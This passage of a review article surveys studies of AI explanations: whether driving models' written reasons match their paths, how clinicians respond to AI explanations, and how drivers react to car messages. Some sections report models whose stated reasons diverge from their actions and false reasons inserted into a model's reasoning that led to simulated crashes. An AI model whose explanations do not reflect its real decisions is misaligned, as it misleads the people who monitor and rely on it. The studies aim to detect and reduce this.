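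If a model acts on its reasons, a false reason can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted the statement that the road was clear into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning. The model hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it wrote its own reasons. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, probably because the car was prominent in the images.

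Karnik and colleagues tried to use this influence to make driving safer. They trained a second network to predict whether a reason would be correct while Alpamayo 1.5 was still writing it, and to steer the choice of words if not. The share of correct reasons rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In one scene, the model had planned to drive on because the light for going straight was green, although its own left-turn arrow was yellow. With a corrected reason, it slowed to a stop.

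The researchers then ran 888 clips in a simulator. On the 300 where the original model had strayed furthest from the human driver's path, the steered model reduced collisions from 46 to 32. Across all 888, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which could be due to chance. A simpler method, writing four reasons and choosing the best, raised correctness to 85.9% but left collisions on the 300 clips at 46. The steered model also called for braking more than twice as often on those clips, so part of its advantage may come from general caution.

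Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models had named, such as a stopped truck, from real footage. They tested 157 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons this way, 164 of Alpamayo-R1's and 104 of AutoVLA's. None of the new reasons treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. But the new path sometimes didn't match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it happened.

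### Unstable reasons as a warning

A reason might be useful as a warning even if it has no influence on the path. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenes, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances, including noise, darkness and fog. They kept the random seed fixed so only the images differed. The reason changed in about a third of the disturbed runs. The path shifted by an average of 21.8 m when the reason changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same.

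These figures are larger than the typical distance between the two paths, because the formula squares the gap at each of 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical gap of about 2.7 m when the reason changed and 0.5 m when it didn't. The researchers called a shift of more than 5 m unsafe, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.6 m.

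A change of even one word set off the alarm. It caught 65% of the unsafe shifts and went off in 10% of the other runs. It worked better in light fog, where it caught 77% with false alarms in 4%, than under heavy noise, where it caught 63% with false alarms in 27%. The model kept describing the lane as clear, with the same confidence, when the images were badly degraded.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on the road than in the test, where the researchers disturbed the images so much that 44% of runs had an unsafe shift. If only 100 of 10,000 moments on the road had one, an alarm with the same average rates would catch 65 of them and give about 1,010 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

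A car also has no fog-free version of a foggy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing reasons from one moment to the next, but haven't tested this. Randomness could make that comparison difficult, since Mayumu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed changed Alpamayo-R1's reason in 88 of 100 clips.

A driving model can change its path while giving the same reason. This happened in 14.3% of 265 runs when Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera's images. Feng and colleagues showed that someone can also cause it by deliberately manipulating the images, so a safety monitor has to check the path as well as the text.

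### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning seems to be functional, since Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model's average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 m when they stopped it from writing reasons.

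Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good outputs, to see whether better driving comes with better reasons. An annotator judged the model's reasons in 200 scenes. Its paths often improved even where its reasons stayed the same or got worse.

Their remedy is to reward consistency during training. They built a critic called Pinocchio, which checks five links in each output:

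- The description of the scene fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
- The path also fits the justification.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the critic's training data. On 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

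The researchers trained their own planner with this reward and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five links were consistent in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. The researchers' planner had a slightly higher path error, at 4.32 m against 4.17 m. A third planner, rewarded for matching expert reasons, reached 57.5% consistency with an error of 4.28 m, so much of the gain in consistency didn't require the new critic.

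Consistency is easier to train than faithfulness. A planner could learn to write a consistent explanation for a path it would have chosen anyway and still pass all five checks. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't rewrite the trained planner's reasons to test whether its path would change to match.

The researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner gave both an appropriate reason and an appropriate path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. Gemini also created the hazards and scored the responses, so any blind spots it has could affect the training labels, the test and the results.

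### Reliance on one family of models

Seven of these 2026 studies tested Alpamayo models, and four of the seven, by Mayumu, Priyadershi, Karnik, Feng and their colleagues, tested no other driving model. Researchers use Alpamayo because NVIDIA has released its weights, which lets them replace a reason in the middle of a run. The results may not apply to other designs, since ORION and AutoVLA behaved differently in the same tests.

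These results may not apply even to the next version of Alpamayo. Inserted reasons had three to five times as much effect on version 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and path. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 had not gone through this training.

Outsiders can't run these tests on commercial robotaxis, because they would need to feed altered images and text into the company's software. If a robotaxi displays "slowing for a cyclist", a passenger can check that there is a cyclist and that the car slows, but only the company can test whether the car would have slowed without the cyclist.

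## Experiments with clinicians

In experiments, an AI's predictions usually make clinicians more accurate. Adding an explanation has had mixed effects, from a gain of about seven percentage points to a loss of about seven. Explanations have not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong advice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. Showing the clinicians heat maps that revealed the bias did not keep them from being misled.

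### Comparing three conditions

To test whether an AI's explanations help doctors diagnose pneumonia, researchers can have doctors diagnose cases alone, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. If the doctors get 70%, 78% and 79% of cases right, the explanation added one percentage point. Without the prediction-only condition, researchers would attribute the full nine-point improvement to the explanation.

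The AI also has to be wrong in some cases, and researchers need to report those cases separately, because average accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases:

| Doctors' correct answers | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| When the AI is wrong | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Total** | **77 of 100** | **82 of 100** |

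The explanation raises accuracy by five points here because it makes doctors follow the AI more often. At a hospital where the AI is right in only 60 of 100 cases, doctors with the same habits would give 68 correct answers without the explanation and 58 with it.

The simplest measure of overreliance is how often doctors give the AI's wrong answer, but some of them would have made the same mistake alone. It is more informative to have each doctor diagnose the case alone first, and then count how often the AI turns a right answer into a wrong one. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

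weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates that a pregnancy is at 200 days, the AI estimates 220 and she settles on 213, she gave the AI's estimate a weight of 13/20, or 0.65. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. A high weight is good only if the AI was closer to the truth than she was. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) therefore count it as over-reliance when a clinician relies on the AI although its estimate is worse than her own, and as under-reliance when she doesn't rely on it although its estimate is better.

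Researchers can also test whether the content of an explanation matters by substituting a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors saw an AI's recommended insulin dose with an explanation that credited the wrong inputs. The doctors were not told that the explanation was false. If false explanations influence doctors as much as real ones, the doctors are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

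### Heat maps and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case they assessed described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A random half of the clinicians saw a heat map with each prediction.

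Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Predictions from biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help them recover.

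One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

This is good evidence that a heat map that reveals a model's fault may not be enough to help clinicians. The researchers had built the fault into the model, so they knew what it was responding to, and the heat maps pointed to it. To benefit, a clinician had to work out from the coloured bones that the model was using age, and then disregard its prediction.

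Heat maps also added little in a smaller study of brain scans. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps to the predictions was not statistically significant. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias, or 15.7% of those it assessed.

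### Individual responses to prototype explanations

Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype network that estimates gestational age from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician assessed 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the network's predictions, and 14.3 days when they could also see the stored image parts that the network used for comparison. The network's own average error was 9.4 days.

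The improvement with the explanations was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real gain of 1.4 days. The researchers also compared the stages using a test meant for separate groups of people, which makes it harder to detect a change within the same group. But the explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the network on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but a hospital can't use these later reports to decide in advance who should see explanations.

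Explanations slightly increased participants' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust in the network or how much they relied on it. By the researchers' definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, an insignificant difference. In the last stage, under-reliance (ignoring good advice) was about twice as common as overreliance. This pattern may be specific to the task, because sonographers normally estimate gestational age from measurements, not by eye.

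### Adding more detail

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, increased the amount of explanation step by step. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked through ten images in each of five conditions:

1. They had no AI.
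2. They saw the AI's classification.
3. They also saw its probability for each of the three classes.
4. They also saw the estimated location of the tumour.
5. The location display also separated high-confidence from low-confidence areas.

Clinicians were more accurate with any version of the AI than without it. When they saw only its classification, they were right about 74% of the time. Adding probabilities made almost no difference, but accuracy was 7.3 points lower when the display showed the tumour's location and 6.8 points lower when it also showed confidence areas. Clinicians also took longer with the most detailed display and found it harder to understand than the plain classification.

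These results are evidence against assuming that more explanation is better, but they don't establish that showing a tumour's location does harm. All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, so they may have been tired by the end. Each set also had only ten images, and the AI was right about 81% of the time in earlier tests. One more AI error in a later set could by itself lower the accuracy of clinicians who followed the AI by up to ten percentage points.

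### Acceptance, confidence and workload

Some studies measure whether clinicians accept the AI's advice rather than whether they make better decisions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 doctors decided on blood products for patients before surgery, first alone and then with AI advice. They were more likely to accept the advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only a plot of Shapley values. Among junior doctors in training, the average weight of advice was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with the plot, and 0.73 with the plot and a clinical interpretation.

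The clinical interpretation probably made the advice more persuasive because it used doctors' own terms. That added persuasiveness would be harmful if the advice were wrong. Doctors who accepted the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction, but these ratings can't show whether they should have accepted it.

Similar caution applies to confidence and workload. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and trainees in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time and which inputs mattered most, along with a summary written by a language model. Each participant assessed five real patients' records with AICare and five without. They reported less mental workload and more confidence with AICare, but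 took about as long as they did without it.

The study compares accuracy for only eight participants, all from one kidney department. They were right in 29 of 40 assessments (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The five senior participants did better with AICare and the three junior ones did worse, but the groups are too small to establish a difference. If the difference is real, it may be because senior clinicians checked the AI's reasoning more thoroughly. In screen recordings, they inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones.

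The AICare study also had no prediction-only condition. It compared AICare with a static summary of the record, so the benefits could come from the predictions, the explanations or better charts.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on written explanations. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

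The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. One group saw a short answer, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a comment on each, and a third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning:

| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
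|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the accuracy figure and the last column count only the first diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

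In one case, a woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer identified a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

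The step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group, but GPT-4 was right about one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to five of those points. Step-by-step reasoning remained significantly better when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. But the differences were not significant when they used only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. This comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

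Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise GPT-4's errors. The last column of the table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers, so their better results with step-by-step reasoning came mainly from receiving better advice and following correct advice more often. The short answers averaged 63 words and often gave reasons too, so the experiment compared long explanations with short ones more than with no explanation.

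The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its staff could easily have picked the list.

### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two related experiments with lay people and doctors. A later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

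In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of skin and judged whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image network was right about ten of the 12 and wrong about two. Participants saw either its prediction with a confidence level, or the prediction with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. Overall, AI advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes, in percentage points, depended on the explanation and on whether the AI was right:

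| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best average result and caused the most overreliance. Compared with no explanation, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed constant, they would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But in a measure of accuracy, a missed melanoma counts the same as an unnecessary visit to a doctor, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

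A separate language model wrote the explanations after receiving the image and the network's prediction, so its text is a post-hoc explanation that can sound convincing for either answer. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the language model pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma.

Lay people were also bad at judging the quality of the text. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still helped participants more than poor heat maps or similar images did. Participants were more confident in their wrong answers when the language model helped them, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

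In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by about 21 percentage points with it. The gain was 25.8 points when they saw only a prediction and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The written explanations did improve how well the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy.

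Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the doctors were rarely right to begin with. They had few correct answers to abandon, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not change their accuracy. The lay people had an easier task with two options, and their accuracy could fall much further.

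A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and this was more common among the students. However, this definition does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two hard cases wrong about 78% of the time, and so could count as deferential. This also makes it less surprising that deferential participants did worse than others before they saw any advice.

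People may defer more to an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. The share of doctors classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when written explanations came first than when doctors made their own diagnosis first. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment, so these results are only modest evidence for requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

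### Which explanations helped, and whom

Explanations that give medical reasons have done better than those that only mark a location, though not consistently. Besides the step-by-step reasoning for radiologists, the clearest positive result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), in which 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Doctors can check a stated reason, such as an irregular border, against the image, but a heat map or a box around a tumour leaves them to work out why the region matters.

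But written reasons are only useful to someone who can check them. Lay people often can't tell whether a border is irregular enough to suggest cancer, so a fluent explanation persuades them whether or not it is right. Xu suggests that clinicians start with a diagnosis in mind and use the explanation to test it, while lay people use the explanation to form their opinion.

The most experienced clinicians don't necessarily benefit most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors, but improved that of radiologists only slightly. Radiologists may already see what the annotations show. In the melanoma study, an analysis of 61 of the dermatologists detected no relationship between their experience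 and how much they benefited from explanations.

Pooling results across studies has not settled what effect explanations have. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians working with language models and found that a clinician with an AI did not always do better than the AI alone. The meta-analysis measures the overall effect of working with the AI, so it can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the answer. Both effects are also hard to combine across experiments, because one team measures days of error, another correct diagnoses and a third acceptance.

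### What simulated cases can't show

Simulated cases let researchers control how often the AI is wrong and compare many clinicians on the same patient. But doctors in these experiments who suspect an error usually can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, doctors diagnosed skin conditions from an image alone, without the patient's age or history. Overreliance may be less common on a ward because doctors have more information to check the AI against, but it could also be more common because they are busier and get interrupted.

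The frequency of errors also matters. The AI was wrong in about one in six cases in the lay experiment and one in five in the step-by-step condition for radiologists. If an AI on a ward is wrong in only one case in 50, doctors may stop checking its explanations, and an experiment with 12 or 20 cases is too short to detect this.

Some experiments are more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, while an experimenter played the nurse and asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs for the next hour. The AI's recommendations were safe for some patients and unsafe for others. This kind of experiment can show whether doctors look at an explanation before they prescribe, but not whether they would still look after months in which the AI had almost always been right, or whether their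 patients would do better.

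## Experiments with drivers and passengers

In experiments, explanations given before a car acted have made people trust it more. There is much less evidence that explanations help drivers take over in time. Wrong explanations lower people's confidence in a car even when it drives well. Most of these results come from simulator studies, often with fewer than 50 volunteers.

### What people in a car can do with an explanation

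A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually look at the scan again, but a driver may have only seconds to take the wheel, and a passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls. Designers may therefore use explanations to direct a driver's attention or reassure a passenger rather than to improve a decision.

Studies often blur three outcomes:

- **Stated trust** is how much people report trusting the car, usually on a questionnaire.
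- **Calibrated trust** follows the car's real reliability, so it is high where the car drives well and low where it doesn't.
- **Takeover performance** is whether a driver takes control when necessary, how quickly, and how well.

Suppose a car can handle 99% of situations in dry weather but only 80% in heavy rain, and drivers rate their trust at 5 out of 7 in both. A display that raises both ratings to 6 increases stated trust but doesn't improve calibration. A display that lowers only the rain rating, to 3, improves calibration although average trust falls. Neither result shows whether drivers would brake in time.

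### What the car is doing and why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12 km simulated course in a car that braked automatically for obstacles. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), a quarter heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a quarter heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

Students who heard the reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. But those who heard both the action and the reason felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for this effect on feelings, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

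The students who disliked the double message steered best, running over the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully.

This result shows that people may dislike the message that helps them most, but it isn't strong evidence about safety. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only this one differed. With six independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 26%. The car also braked by itself in emergencies, so the experiment didn't test whether drivers could take over from it.

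### Before or after the manoeuvre

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated car that drove itself throughout. Each person took four drives. The car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, explained them within a second afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained what it planned and asked for permission.

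People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explanations afterwards didn't raise trust, and when the two timings were averaged, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation. Asking for permission didn't raise trust ratings either, and people judged the car that asked less intelligent than the one that only announced its plans. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly among the four drives.

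Timing may not fully explain the result, because the events differed between drives. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle in the drive with early explanations and changed lanes around a stopped truck in the drive with late ones. But the result fits earlier work cited by Du and colleagues. In three studies, explanations before the action improved attitudes. In another, *Why do I have to drive now?*, explaining a takeover request afterwards helped drivers feel they understood it but didn't significantly increase their trust.

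A car can give seven seconds' notice only of events it can foresee. At 50 km/h it travels 97 metres in that time, so it can announce a lane change for roadworks that far ahead, but it cannot give the same notice of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

### When people want an explanation

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people to imagine being passengers in 38 short driving videos and rate how much they needed an explanation. Average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2 out of 10. Participants tended to agree that near-crashes needed an explanation, but disagreed about ordinary driving. Those whom the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did.

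Thirteen of these 18 people rated a self-driving car's explanations as fairly reliable without having heard any, although 14 had little trust in such cars.

Passengers may also have questions that designers didn't expect. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) points out that most systems decide for passengers which questions to answer. The researchers showed people 30-second drives and let them type questions to the car, while a team member secretly wrote the answers. Answering only on request avoids unwanted messages, but it doesn't help a driver who is about to hit something and has no time to ask.

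### Wrong explanations of good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in three versions. The driving was identical and always safe, but the car's explanation changed. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it said so in one version, said it was braking for a cyclist in another, and said it was merging right because of a cyclist in the third.

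| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People lost confidence in the driving although they could see that it hadn't changed. Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash. These effects may be larger than on a real ride, because each person watched the same scene with all three explanations and could easily compare them. The study also had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether correct explanations were better than none.

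The drop in confidence can be reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. If a car's explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist, the car may have misidentified him, and next time the mistake could matter. But tests of driving models showed that a written reason can be wrong when the path is right, and in that case the error reveals little about the driving. A passenger who hears a wrong explanation can't tell whether the car misidentified something or only the explanation was wrong.

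Vague explanations can hide such mistakes. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) took 39 people on three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two, the explanations were specific but some contained errors, such as calling a car a van. One of these rides had errors in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other had errors in 12 of 24. The car drove safely on all three rides.

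| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wanting to take over | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

People felt no safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right, so there is little to gain from vague explanations in a car with good perception. In a car with bad perception, vague explanations could keep passengers calm, but the passengers would then trust the car more than they should. The researchers made sure that the errors never affected the driving, so the extra anxiety was unnecessary in their simulator, but people should worry if a car on a real road misidentifies half of what it sees.

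### Taking over when the car fails

The most direct recent test of takeovers is Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*. In a driving simulator, 48 drivers each met six hazards that the car didn't handle, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alarm. Depending on their group, drivers saw one of four things projected on the road ahead:

1. They saw no extra information.
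2. They saw boxes around the objects the car had detected.
3. They saw a green line for the car's planned path.
4. They saw both the boxes and the line.

When the car failed, either no box appeared around the hazard or the green line ran straight through it, so an attentive driver could spot the problem.

Drivers who saw only boxes reported the best awareness of the situation, 0.6 points above the group with no display on a scale up to 7. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered awareness by about 0.45 points. Trust, however, was about 16 points higher with the path alone and 21 points higher with both than with no display (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). Drivers gave these ratings straight after scenes where the car had failed, so the extra trust was probably poorly calibrated.

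Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, and the display had no significant overall effect on how often they did. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. The study could easily have missed a useful effect, because the researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized one.

Wang and colleagues argue that displays help indirectly, by improving awareness, because drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. But drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, so someone who had just braked in time might have reported good awareness for that reason. The simulator also counted any firm movement of the brake or steering wheel as a successful takeover and skipped the rest of the scene, so the study measured whether drivers reacted, not whether they would have avoided a crash.

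Other studies have had better results. Wang and colleagues cite one in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. Omeiza and colleagues cite work by Kunze and colleagues on displays of the car's uncertainty. An animated heartbeat helped people calibrate their trust, and a display at the edge of their vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. Showing uncertainty makes sense because it can rise when the car becomes less reliable, but it won't warn a driver about a hazard that the car misses while its uncertainty is low.

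### Explaining less, and explaining alarming events

A spoken explanation takes time and attention. At 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" lasts almost three seconds, so the car in the experiment by Koo and colleagues would have started braking before the sentence ended. The researchers think drivers disliked the double message because it gave them too much to process.

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested selective speech with 41 passengers in virtual reality. On some rides, a voice explained every event immediately. On others, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds before giving news such as a later arrival time, and didn't mention events such as a pedestrian crossing in full view.

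Passengers rated selective speech as much less intrusive (2.1 instead of 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Their average trust was the same, but they found selective speech less useful (3.7 instead of 4.5). It was less useful because it left out some events, while delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones. This is a good reason to delay routine information rather than drop it.

Silence also has drawbacks that a measure of interruption doesn't capture. Some passengers took an announcement as confirmation that the car had detected the pedestrian, and one complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers' pupils also widened more during the silent events. This can be a sign of mental effort, so silence doesn't necessarily make a ride more restful. People who already trusted automated cars liked selective speech much more than people who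 didn't, so a single setting is unlikely to suit both.

The case for explaining more is therefore strongest for rare or alarming events. People agree more on wanting an explanation of these events, and passengers in *When2Talk* wanted to know at once that the car had detected the emergency vehicle. A short message may be enough; one passenger asked only for "a short acknowledgment".

Visual explanations may also add less mental load than spoken ones. In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested visual explanations on mixed-reality displays in real vehicles. Showing what the car had detected improved passengers' trust, sense of safety and awareness without adding mental load, even when the display didn't give a reason for the car's actions. If passengers feel overwhelmed, the researchers suggest showing explanations only in risky traffic.

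### Talking assistants and remote operators

Language models let cars hold conversations, and a friendly voice can raise trust without explaining anything. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared a ChatGPT-based voice assistant with a scripted one. Drivers felt more emotional trust in the ChatGPT version (3.8 versus 2.6), but not significantly more trust in its competence. A questionnaire that combined the two kinds of trust could overstate how competent drivers thought the assistant was.

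Waymo's planned assistant, based on Google's Gemini, has no access to real-time driving data, according to Just Auto's *Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi*. It can pass on a request to pull over, but if a passenger asks why the car has just braked, it could at best give a guess.

Remote operators who help stuck driverless cars need to quickly understand a scene they did not witness. An explanation such as "stopped because cones block both lanes" could save them time, but recent experiments have concentrated on controls and on alerts, which draw an operator's attention without explaining what the car has got wrong. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide cars through roadworks using three control methods, with up to four cars needing help at once. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard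 Monitoring* (2026) found that vibration alerts, alone or with visual ones, improved supervisors' reported awareness without increasing workload.

### What simulators and volunteers can't show

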